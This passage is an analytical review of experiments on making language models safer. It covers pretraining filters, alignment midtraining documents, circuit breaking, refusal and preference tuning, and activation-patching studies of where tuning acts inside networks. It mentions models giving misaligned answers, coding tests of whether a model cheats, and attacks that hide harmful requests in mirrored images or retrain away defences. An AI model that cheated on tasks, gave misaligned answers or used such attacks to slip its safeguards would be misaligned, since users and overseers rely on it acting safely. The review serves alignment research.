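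Tice and colleagues defend using one run per combination by citing other research that found training to be fairly stable across random seeds, and by noting that they checked several wordings and several points during midtraining. These checks are useful, but they all measure variation within a run.

If identical runs differed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction of +8.8 in the base models would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, including the variation between formats, and would no longer be clearly different from zero. The effect of the examples would still be clear. Filtering's effect on tuned models also trained on the examples would be indistinguishable from chance. Training each of the four combinations three times would cost about $420,000.

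The general ability tests suggest that variation between runs could be a problem. On a test of elementary science, the tuned models scored 85% with neither component, 83% with filtering, 74% with the examples and 84% with both. The interaction is +12 points, the same as on a test of everyday physical reasoning. It is hard to see why removing text about AI would protect a model's knowledge of elementary science from the added documents. If chance differences between runs, such as the changed order of the ordinary text, can produce an interaction of 12 points in science scores, they could also produce one of 8.8 points in misaligned answers.

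The result for the model with neither component needs particular caution. O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained this model for *Deep Ignorance*, so it was not part of the same batch of runs. It also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by position. Presenting the answers in both orders prevents this tendency from favouring the misaligned answer, but the tendency still pulls the rate towards 50%, the score of a model that chooses by position alone. The rate of 44.7% may therefore partly reflect difficulty with the format.

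Both single-component effects are measured relative to this cell, so an error in it would affect several results. If the true rate were 4 points lower, the effect of filtering alone would be 9.8 points instead of 13.8, the effect of the examples alone would be 31.5 instead of 35.5, and the interaction would fall to +4.8.

### Documents that resemble the test

The added examples describe the same situations as the article questions, so a model could answer them well by recognising a familiar story. The textbook questions are a partial check on this, and the examples reduced misaligned answers to them from 39.6% to 5.9%. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-answer format, and many of the topics overlap.

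Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with kind and reliable AI characters, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. This worked far less well than the matched documents. They acknowledge that the main reason may be how closely the matched documents resemble the questions, though they note that stories devote many words to plot and scenery. Baines and colleagues found a related pattern with two charter rules that never came up in tuning. Midtraining documents raised one model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, but the gain shrank when the documents described the rules instead of giving worked demonstrations.

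The baseline rate of misaligned answers also matters. OLMo 3 7B, a model of similar size trained without these documents, gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time without a system prompt. That is close to the 13.2% rate with the examples, and less than half the rate of the tuned model with neither component. OLMo 3 differs from the experimental models in many ways, so this comparison is not an estimate of any component's effect, but it suggests that the examples could reduce misaligned answers by less in a better-trained model.

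OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training but no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the aligned version did best and the misaligned version worst, as in their study, but the gaps were smaller.

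The differences largely disappeared on more realistic tests. In five of seven chat evaluations, the aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same, and each did better in one of the other two. Both scored at least as well as the version without documents. OpenAI suggests that any text about misalignment may make the issue more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the text does. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether it cheats, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

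OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens of documents and added them late, so using more documents or adding them earlier might have had more effect. Even so, the 35.5-point fall in the original experiment is best understood as an effect on answers to questions like those in the documents. A developer who wants to attribute safer behaviour in real use to the examples would need to repeat the crossed experiment with a test of that behaviour.

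## Crossed training runs: filtering, refusal training and later tuning

Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI systems. Other developers filter out dangerous facts or offensive language, then train the model to refuse harmful requests. If filtering and later training act along separate pathways, a developer can change one without changing the other's effect, but if they share a pathway, filtering may remove something the later training depends on.

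An early study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), treated feedback throughout pretraining and feedback added later as alternatives. It trained small models on 3.3 billion tokens, using automatic scores for toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. Some models had this feedback throughout, through either filtering or labels marking each passage as good or bad. Others had ordinary pretraining first, with feedback only in the last half or last tenth of training. For leaks of personal information, labelling throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for feedback in the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth.

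No model was trained with feedback early on and then without it, so the experiment identifies the benefit of starting feedback earlier and continuing it, but not the benefit of early feedback alone. Filtering was also among the safest methods, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Korbak and colleagues concluded that undesirable text should stay in the training data, with labels to stop the model from imitating it.

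### Filtering and circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues crossed their filter for biological threats with *circuit breaking*, testing models with neither measure, with each alone and with both. Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text by pushing the resulting internal signals away from their original pattern, while keeping the signals for harmless text steady.

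The tests were multiple-choice questions on biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. One set had 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of research papers. Its closed-book version gave the model only the question, while its open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

| Test condition | Does filtering keep scores low? | Does circuit breaking? |
|---|---|---|
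| Question only | yes | yes |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | no | yes |
| Further training on unrelated, harmless text | yes | no |
| Further training and answer supplied | no | no |

The open-book test comes close to measuring a controlled direct effect, because it gives every model the relevant knowledge. Filtering made little difference on this test, so it probably affected closed-book scores by leaving the model without that knowledge. Circuit breaking still lowered scores, so it must also affect something else, presumably the model's ability to use the knowledge.

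Further training on harmless text restored the scores of models with circuit breaking but left those of filtered models unchanged. This suggests that the two defences work through different pathways. If circuit breaking were only a stronger version of the same defence, as the open-book result alone would allow, anything that undid it should also have undone filtering. Two pathways also explain why no model withstood the combined attack, even with both defences, since further training can undo circuit breaking and the prompt can supply what filtering removed.

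This is good evidence for separate pathways to correct answers about biology, but not to other outcomes. The experiment does not test whether filtering changes refusals, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations. Reading a fact in an abstract is also easier than recalling it and working out how to apply it.

How much each measure contributed is less clear. On ordinary questions, each measure alone brought scores down towards the level of guessing, so combining them could add little. The combination did better than either measure alone on some harder tests, such as those with worked examples in the prompt. Against attempts to retrain the models on dangerous material, filtering remained effective more than ten times as long as the defences added after pretraining, and circuit breaking added at most a little to the protection from filtering.

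O'Brien and colleagues also tested a third component, adding deliberately false biology to the last phase of pretraining. It gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, although they had expected it to suppress dangerous knowledge further. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well. Guessing can earn a substantial score on such tests, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set of questions.

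### Stacked measures

Crossed experiments are expensive, so researchers often add measures one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They used a classifier to rate web text for harm and changed the pretraining data in four steps. Every model then had the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, followed by a short round of training on school mathematics. Such training is harmless in itself but tends to weaken refusals. The table gives the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests with which the model complied.

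| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | |
| Only text rated harmless | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus harmful text rewritten to explain its context | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus articles on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Only the first change, which adds filtering, measures a component's effect by itself. Each later change measures the effect of adding a component to those already added. Four components have 16 possible combinations and 24 possible orders, and this design covers five combinations and one order.

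The articles brought the final reduction of 5.1 points, the smallest of the three. Maini and colleagues, who call the articles moral education, write that they brought the largest gain, but the last row has the lowest rate because that model has every measure.

Even that figure could understate or overstate the articles' effect on their own. The researchers produced them by rewriting the refusal dialogues, so the two datasets probably teach a model much the same thing, and whichever was added second would seem less useful. Two more models, one with only the dialogues added to the harmless text and one with only the articles, would show the effect of each without the other. A third, with rewritten passages added to unfiltered text, would show whether rewriting helps only after filtering.

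Maini and colleagues then inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining and had the finished model avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. This brought the rate down to 8.4%, but the step changes both the training and how the model generates text. They also report a rate of about 30% when they introduced the tag only during instruction tuning and about 8% when they introduced it in pretraining. The 30% model had standard pretraining, while the 8% figure matches the result for the model with all the other measures. If it is the same model, the rewritten text, dialogues and articles may explain some of the difference attributed to the timing of the tag.

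The apparent contribution of the whole pretraining package also depends on when it is measured. Before instruction tuning, the attack success rate was 44% with standard pretraining and 11% with the package, on prompts adapted for untuned models. Immediately after instruction tuning, both rates were near zero. The difference reappeared after the mathematics training. The pretraining measures therefore seem redundant with the safety tuning until something disturbs that tuning, after which they have a large effect.

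### How filtering can weaken refusal

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is hard to reconcile with the isolation condition that filtering should not change which requests a model refuses. To give a harmful answer, a model must comply and produce harmful content. Removing harmful text from the training data should make the content less harmful, or at worst leave it unchanged. If we treat all requests alike, the filtered model must then have complied with at least 13% more requests than the unfiltered one to produce this rise. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

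Sam and colleagues followed this up with the same kind of model and much the same safety material. They trained models on text rated harmless and introduced the safety material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Before instruction tuning, under ordinary sampling, the model that never received the safety material was the least safe, and those that received it after 20% or 60% were the safest. After instruction tuning and mathematics training, starting at 20% worked best.

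The safe-only model also answered only 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model with safety material from the start, although their averages across seven ability tests were only 1.1 points apart. The trivia covered ordinary facts rather than dangerous ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with less knowledge is safer.

Sam and colleagues' experiment identifies the effect of adding safety material to filtered data, which could be large even if filtering did no damage. It doesn't identify the effect of filtering, because they had no model trained on unfiltered text. The unfiltered comparison comes from an earlier study by Maini and colleagues. The two studies are not independent, because all five people who wrote the later one also worked on the earlier one.

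An earlier start also meant more safety material, but Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most material were not consistently the safest. This rules out that more is always better, but a moderate amount could still be best.

They also looked for a possible mediator by training a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal signals. The classifier worked better the earlier the safety material began. However, the model with the earliest start was the safest only when it also used the warning tag to choose its words. Under ordinary sampling, models with a later start were safer even though their signals were less distinct, which suggests that clearer recognition alone was not enough to produce safe behaviour.

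Together, the two studies make the isolation condition implausible for filters that remove all kinds of harmful text. They don't establish how large the violation is, because the only direct comparison is between two models, which differed by 5 points, and another pair of training runs might give a different result.

### Toxic text and later detoxification

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect of this kind in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. For each mixture they trained two models with different seeds, then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 with and without preference tuning by DPO.

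| | Without preference tuning | With preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| 10% toxic text | 49.5 | 27.5 |

If we treat the clean corpus as a filtered version of the other one, filtering lowers toxicity by 8.1 points in untuned models and raises it by 11.4 in tuned ones. Preference tuning lowers toxicity by 22.1 points in models trained on toxic text and by 2.5 in models that weren't. The effect of filtering also reverses on a second test, where it lowers toxicity by 14.9 points in untuned models and raises it by 16.7 in tuned ones.

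This is a crossover interaction, so a developer who compared only untuned models would choose the wrong corpus. It is much more convincing than the small reversal that Tice and colleagues found, because it is larger, appears on both tests and holds for every share of toxic text from 5% to 20%.

After supervised fine-tuning alone, the reversal was much smaller. The model trained with 10% toxic text scored 37.6 and the clean one 39.3. Developers usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning. If Li and colleagues did so, DPO itself lowered toxicity by 10.2 points in the first model and by 0.4 in the clean one. The interaction in the table, nearly 20 points, would then come about equally from supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

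Li and colleagues think toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else. In a tiny artificial network, they found that the more common a kind of data was in training, the less its internal representation overlapped with those of other kinds. In the real models, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better from the internal signals of a model trained with 25% toxic text than from those of the clean model. These results make the explanation plausible, but the training runs varied only the text and the later treatment. They therefore identify the interaction between the two without showing that it works through the more distinct representation.

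The evidence is weaker for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Without an intervention on the models' internal signals, 200 such prompts succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with toxic text. With a strong intervention, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. This 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, before allowing for variation between training runs.

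The experiment also uses an unusual kind of filtering. The amount of clean text was fixed, so the clean models trained on less text overall, and 4chan is more extreme than most of what a filter would remove. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment, and do not recommend 10% as a general target.

### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering out material on biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because some filtering targets *knowledge*, such as precise scientific facts, and some targets *propensities*, such as a tendency to use toxic language or go along with harmful requests. A model can acquire a propensity from many sources and may need examples of bad behaviour in order to avoid it. Precise facts come from few documents, and a model that never sees those documents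 is unlikely to work the facts out.

Rathi and Radford's medical experiment fits this proposal. They filtered out knowledge, and their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from Maini and colleagues, whose filter targeted harmful text in general. The filtered versions did not consistently withstand further training better than the unfiltered ones.

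The proposal implies that, in a safety package, filtering out dangerous facts works mainly by leaving the model without that knowledge, while filtering out toxic or generally harmful text also changes how well later training works. I find this a convincing summary of the results so far, but it relies on comparisons between studies that also differ in model size, tests and later training. A direct test would make four versions of one corpus by removing dangerous facts, toxic text, both or neither, train a model on each, and then give all four models the same refusal training. If the proposal is right, removing toxic text, but not dangerous facts, would reduce how much the models gain from refusal training.

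Even then, the two kinds of text would overlap. A detailed account of a poisoning contains technical facts and shows what harmful intent looks like. Filtering individual words, as Rathi and Radford did, might remove the facts but leave enough of the story for the model to recognise a harmful request.

### Supervised tuning crossed with reinforcement learning

Later training also has several components. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (Weng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separated two of its stages in a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 examples in which a model answers, checks its answer against a safety policy and revises it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe and helpful answers in the same format. The table gives the average share of safe answers under three kinds of attack that combine text and images.

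| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without supervised tuning | 43.9% | 81.6% |
| With supervised tuning | 90.2% | 98.9% |

The figure for both stages is the average of the full model's results on the three attacks (99.9%, 97.0% and 99.8%). Supervised tuning adds 46.3 points by itself and 17.3 when the model also has reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adds 37.7 points by itself and 8.7 after supervised tuning. The experiment includes all four combinations of the two stages, so it identifies these contributions for this model and these attacks. The separate gains add up to 84.0 points, but the most the model could gain was 56.1, so we can't infer from the smaller joint gain that the stages duplicate each other's effects.

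The average also hides a difference between the attacks. On the hardest one, which conceals a harmful request in a mirrored image, the untreated model was safe 6.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 59.5%, and supervised tuning alone raised it to 90.5%. On the other two attacks, the published averages imply about 92.7% for reinforcement learning alone and 90.1% for supervised tuning alone. Supervised tuning's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the mirrored images, and a developer worried about other attacks could reasonably rank reinforcement learning first.

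Weng and colleagues also found that, on the mirrored images, fewer than 40% of the fully trained model's first answers were safe, but over 90% were safe after revision. This is some evidence about the pathway, since most of the improvement on this attack appears only when the model reconsiders its answer. A model trained without the revision step might still do better than this model's first answers did, because training rewarded a safe first answer less than a third as much as a safe revised one. The comparison also doesn't show which stage made revision effective, because it covers only the model trained with both stages.

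Reinforcement learning, like preference tuning on a model's own pairs, depends on what the model already produces. The 8.7 points therefore include the benefit of learning from the better attempts the model makes after supervised tuning.

### Preference tuning switched on and off

Of the 2026 experiments, *Similar Models Learn Differently* comes closest to testing preference tuning alone. It measured refusals before and after DPO in models that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. DPO reduced refusal by 8.2 points less in the safety-text branch than in the web-text branch. This difference is the interaction between the safety text and DPO, and its standard deviation across three seeds was only 0.9. Most of it came from one set of prompts, where the difference was 16.2 points, compared with 3.3 and 5.2 on the other two sets.

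One of the other branches used web text from a different quality filter, and this gave little or no protection. So changing the filter doesn't necessarily change the effect of preference tuning. However, both filters selected for general quality, and neither was designed to remove dangerous or toxic material.

The protection also held outside preference tuning, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both learned it equally well, but the safety-text branch again lost far less of its refusal behaviour. This suggests that the safety text made refusal more durable under further training in general, so pretraining data and later tuning share at least one pathway, through refusal.

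In image generation, *No Safe Dose* (2026) crossed the share of unsafe images in the pretraining data with later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on only safe images still increased the rate of unsafe output at every level of filtering. Models pretrained without any flagged images also produced some unsafe ones. Using SafeCLIP, an encoder adapted for safety, lowered that remaining rate to 9.6%, so part of the problem lay in the encoder, which the image filter did not change.

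No published study appears to have crossed preference tuning alone with a filter for dangerous knowledge while recording refusals and harmful content separately. The tuned models from Tice and colleagues combine supervised and preference tuning, and the models from O'Brien and colleagues have neither. Yet preference tuning takes the least compute of any stage to switch off. Each preference-tuning (DPO) run by Tice and colleagues took five hours on six processors, a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. A developer who saves each model just before preference tuning already has the versions without it and only needs to test them.

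## Interventions inside the trained network

A developer who has saved a copy of a model from just before preference tuning can give the same prompt to that copy and the tuned model, and record the internal values each computes while producing its answer. The developer can then run the tuned model on that prompt again, replacing some of its internal values with those recorded from the earlier copy.

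Let A be 1 for the tuned version of the model and 0 for the untuned one, M a set of internal values, and Y the output. Y(1, M(0)) is then the output of the tuned model with M copied from the untuned run. No clinical trial can observe this kind of mixed outcome, so researchers studying patients have to assume cross-world independence to estimate its average. With a network, researchers can calculate it for every prompt, because they can run the same prompt through both versions, and the same input always gives the same output if they fix any random choice of words.

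Because the unit of analysis is a prompt, the results describe only this pair of models. Another run of the same preference tuning might produce a model with different internal mechanisms.

### Activation patching

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains *neurons*, which each produce one number for a given input, and *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. The values they produce are called *activations*. *Activation patching* means copying activations from one run of a network into another. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual procedure for one model and two prompts:

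1. Run the model on a normal prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run it on the normal prompt again, but replace the activation of one chosen part with the value saved from the altered prompt. Let all the later parts recompute.
3. Compare the output with that of the unpatched normal run.

In one experiment, the normal prompt paired cities with the capitals of their countries and ended with a city for the model to match. The altered prompt paired universities with telephone calling codes. Copying the activations of two attention heads from the altered prompt to the normal one put the capital of the altered prompt's country among the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time. That capital was not the correct answer to either prompt, so the two heads apparently carry information about the country rather than the answer.

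The method draws heavily on *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which applied natural effects to gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the small model GPT-2 continued with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The treatment is the change of word, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues changed the word but kept the mediator at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" and set the mediator to its "man" value.

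These are the pure direct and pure indirect effects. Vig and colleagues found that they nearly added up to the total, which surprised them because the network is so non-linear. The indirect effect was concentrated in a few places. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

### Patching along one path

An ordinary patch affects everything that depends on the patched part. *Path patching* limits the change to a chosen path. For example, if an early part K influences the output Y both directly and through a later part M, path patching can isolate the effect along K → M → Y.

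1. Run the untreated and treated conditions, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the untreated condition again, but give M the treated value of K as its input. Keep everything else that feeds into M at its untreated value, and save the new value of M.
3. Run the untreated condition once more with this new value of M in place. K keeps its untreated value everywhere else.

The output is Y(0, K(0), M(0, K(1))), which is unidentifiable in people because K is a recanting witness. In a network, the researcher can use both values of K by sending a different one along each connection.

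Suppose K measures how much dangerous knowledge a model retrieves for a request, and tuning lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2. The refusal signal M equals K, and the harmfulness of the output is K × (1 − M). Harmfulness is 0.16 both before and after tuning, so the total effect is zero. Path patching shows that the change in K would raise harmfulness by 0.48 if it reached only the refusal signal, and lower it by 0.12 if it reached only the answer.

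Those two effects add up to 0.36 instead of zero because the pathways interact. We can use path patching to compute every term for any order of switching on the pathways, but it gives no basis for choosing one order over another.

### Patching between two versions of a model

To study a change in training, researchers keep the prompt fixed and patch between models. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from the standard two-prompt procedure. It treats the result as evidence of where information flows, and tests the model's weights separately to find where the change originates. A neuron can carry much of a tuning effect even if tuning changed only earlier layers.

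M can be copied in either direction. Copying M from the tuned run into the untuned model gives the output Y(0, M(1)), and the change from Y(0) is the pure indirect effect. Copying M from the untuned run into the tuned model gives Y(1, M(0)), and the drop from Y(1) is the total indirect effect. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's names for these directions, *denoising* and *noising* respectively. It uses "natural indirect effect" for noising, while Vig and colleagues use it for denoising, so a patching result needs to be reported with its formula, just as a medical result does.

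Patching between models also requires an activation to have the same role in both. This is plausible for preference tuning, which starts from the untuned model's weights and often changes them very little, so patching can help explain the effect of tuning. But when two models are pretrained separately, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, a neuron in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Patching therefore can't help explain the effect of a pretraining filter unless researchers can reliably translate between the two networks.

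Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, split a base model and its instruction-tuned version at about 60% of their depth and combined the earlier and later layers in all four possible ways. At the point where the two original models would first choose different tokens, Zhou measured how strongly each combination favoured the tuned model's choice, in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

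Across five model families, replacing the base model's later layers with tuned ones added an average of 0.76 logits when the earlier layers came from the base model and 2.44 when the earlier layers were also tuned. If we treat the signal passing from the earlier layers to the later ones as the mediator, 0.76 is the pure direct effect of tuning, 2.44 is the total direct effect, and the difference of 1.68 is the interaction. A developer who tested the later layers only inside the tuned model would credit them with all 2.44 logits, although more than two thirds of that depends on changes to the earlier layers.

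The interaction can be small. In a version of Llama tuned for mathematics, the later layers added 3.43 logits on mathematical prompts when paired with the base model's earlier layers and 3.28 when paired with the tuned ones.

Zhou also ran a controlled experiment with two training sets that taught identical answers in identical formats. One set requested each format in ordinary language, and the other used invented codes. Models trained on either set produced the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but the interaction was larger with the codes, by 5.56 logits in one base model and 4.18 in another. The difference was positive in all six pairs of runs and ranged from 2.1 to 9.5 logits. Similarly, two datasets with the same refusals might produce equally safe models in which the effect is divided differently inside the network.

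For a published series of Llama models, the interaction with the base model was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after final reinforcement learning. Zhou warns against dividing the series by stage, so the increase of 1.27 should not be read as DPO's effect. Each model was compared with the original base, at the points where that particular model first departs from it. To study DPO, a developer would need to patch between the models saved immediately before and after it. The measurements also cover single tokens, mostly on prompts unrelated to safety, so they don't show how much of a model's overall safety comes from its later layers.

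### Which neurons lower toxicity

The most detailed attempts to divide a safety effect among a network's components concern DPO and toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tuned GPT-2 Medium on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its weights hardly changed. The neurons that promoted toxic words were still there but less active, because small changes across earlier layers had shifted their inputs.

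Lee and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, which brought the score back up to 0.458. This is good evidence that DPO bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. It is weaker evidence that DPO worked mainly by reducing the activity of those neurons, since boosting them enough could override a safeguard elsewhere in the network.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation in four models. In each untuned model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average values after DPO, and made no other changes. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

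Yang and colleagues then looked at all the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state. They sorted the neurons by whether this vector pointed towards or away from toxicity, and by whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. They then patched the four groups cumulatively. The table, calculated from their toxicity scores, shows the share of DPO's total effect that each group adds when patched after the groups above it.

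| Group added | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Away from toxicity, negative activation | 57% | 9% | 55% | 62% |
| Towards toxicity, negative activation | 7% | 29% | 12% | 22% |
| Away from toxicity, positive activation | 16% | 44% | 19% | 32% |
| All four (before rounding) | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

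The last row is strong evidence that the effect is spread far beyond the obviously toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues point out that totals can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out neurons that DPO pushed towards toxicity.

The shares for individual groups are much less reliable, because four groups can be patched in 24 orders and the experiment used only one. In Llama, the groups are almost equal in size and contribute similarly to the internal measure of toxicity, yet the first group patched gets 3% of the effect and the last gets 44%. One explanation is that small shifts don't change the model's words until enough accumulate, which would give a larger share to whichever group was patched last. Patching the groups in reverse order would test this.

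A natural indirect effect gives each prompt the activations that the tuned model would have on that prompt, but Yang and colleagues used one average per neuron for every prompt and position. Their patch therefore both shifts the activations and removes their normal variation, which is closer to setting a mediator to a fixed value, as in a controlled effect. Patching the untuned model with its own averages would show how much of the fall in toxicity comes from the loss of variation alone.

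Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, avoided averages by patching activations while the model generated its answer. At each step, they ran the tuned model on the text so far, copied chosen activations into the untuned model, and generated the next token with the patched model. In each of three models, they chose the roughly 20,000 neurons whose activations DPO had changed most, which made up 3% to 6% of the model's neurons.

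In models already trained with supervised fine-tuning, patching these neurons closed 67% to 104% of the gap in safety scores between the models before and after DPO, depending on the model and the test. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Chen and colleagues also found essentially the same neurons in different random trials, which is some evidence that the result extends beyond one training run.

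This is close to a pure indirect effect, except that the copied activations come from the tuned model as it processes the patched model's text, not from the tuned model's own answer. After the first few words, that text may differ from anything the tuned model would have generated. Copying activations from the tuned model's own answer would make little sense, because they would belong to different words.

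The tuning method also guarantees part of the result, because Chen and colleagues let training change the model only by rescaling these kinds of neurons. The whole effect of DPO therefore had to pass through them, and the informative finding is that few of them were enough. The tokens most closely associated with the leading safety neurons had no obvious connection to safety, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that recognisably toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect.

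### Fixing a mediator during training

Patching changes the model's computation while it answers and leaves its training unchanged. Researchers can also intervene on an internal variable during training, in which case the experimental unit is again the training run.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds directions in a model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. It removes those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them, but nothing is removed when the finished model runs. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning on flawed data raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 20%, while fine-tuning with the concept removed raises it only to 5%. The remaining 3-point increase is close to a controlled direct effect, with the concept set to zero during training. The other 15 points depended on the concept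 being available while the model learned.

Calling those 15 points the natural indirect effect would be a mistake, for the same reason that subtracting a controlled effect from a total effect fails to isolate the indirect effect in medicine. The finished model can also use the concept again, since the restriction applies only during training. If the removed directions carried other information, the 15 points would include the effect of losing it.

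*Preventative steering*, also from 2025, uses "persona vectors", directions that represent character traits such as sycophancy. It adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. Adding the vector shifts the mediator but does not hold it at a set value, so the result is not a controlled direct effect. It is easier to treat the vector as a component of training and compare four kinds of run, with and without the fine-tuning data and with and without the vector.

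Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, made mediation analysis part of the training objective. They attached a new output stage to an existing network so that information could reach the output only through a set of labelled concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft. Training applied a penalty when absent concepts affected the output, when the active concepts together failed to reproduce the right output, and when concepts interacted.

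The method estimates interventional indirect effects, with a separate term for any remaining interaction. Discouraging interactions during training is a sensible way to make shares of the effect meaningful, but the shares then describe the new output stage and not the original network. The tests covered aircraft control, driving and bird photographs, so it is still unclear whether the approach would help with safety tuning.

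### Backups and dropped interactions

Disabling an important part of a network can make it look unimportant, because other parts can compensate. Researchers call this *self-repair*, or the Hydra effect. A standard example is GPT-2 completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 has a main group of attention heads for this task and a group of backups that become active when researchers disable the main ones.

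Using ordinary patching, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the backups at 0.74 and the main heads at 0.14. They then repeated the test while *pinning* later parts of the network, holding them at the values they had before the patch so that they could not compensate. This time the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

The pinned score is a path-specific effect, because it excludes any influence that passes through the pinned parts. It suits someone asking which heads normally produce the safe behavior. A developer asking whether the model would stay safe without a particular part needs the unpinned score, because the backups would also operate in the real model.

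Scoring parts one at a time can fail even when no part is a backup for another. Suppose either of two heads can trigger a refusal. Patching either head alone leaves the refusal rate at 80%, but patching both lowers it to 20%. Each head therefore scores zero individually, although together they account for 60 percentage points. The Shapley value assigns 30 points to each.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, because 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead train a program to find sets with large joint effects, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. On five language and arithmetic tasks in three models, its rankings were better than approximations that need less compute, and at least as good as exact scores for individual heads, at identifying heads that one task needs and other tasks don't. None of these tasks tested safety,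 but the same approach could divide the effect of DPO.

Dropping interactions is sometimes harmless. Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of attention heads summed to within 12% of their joint effect. But in Zhou's experiments, the interactions were often larger than the pure direct effects, so developers should measure interactions before reporting each component's share of the effect.

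### Unnatural states and the choice of mediator

A patched network may enter a state that no prompt would produce. The tuned model's later layers were trained on input from its own earlier layers, so their response to activations from the untuned model might reflect the mismatch more than the effect of tuning. Patching could also activate a route that the model never normally uses.

Y(1, M(0)) is still correct, since its definition specifies exactly that combination. But this weakens the practical case for natural effects, which is that they predict what would happen if someone removed one consequence of a treatment. If a developer retrained the model to leave M unchanged, the later layers would adapt to the untuned signal, and that model might behave quite differently from the patched one.

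Defenders of patching respond by testing for technical artefacts. Zhou confirmed that copying a model's own signal back into it reproduced the original output exactly. Correcting for a possible rotation between the two models' internal coordinates hardly changed the interaction, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. The interaction also stayed positive at every cut from 40% of the depth to the final layer. These results make an artefact unlikely, but Zhou accepts that the hybrids do not show how a model behaves in normal use.

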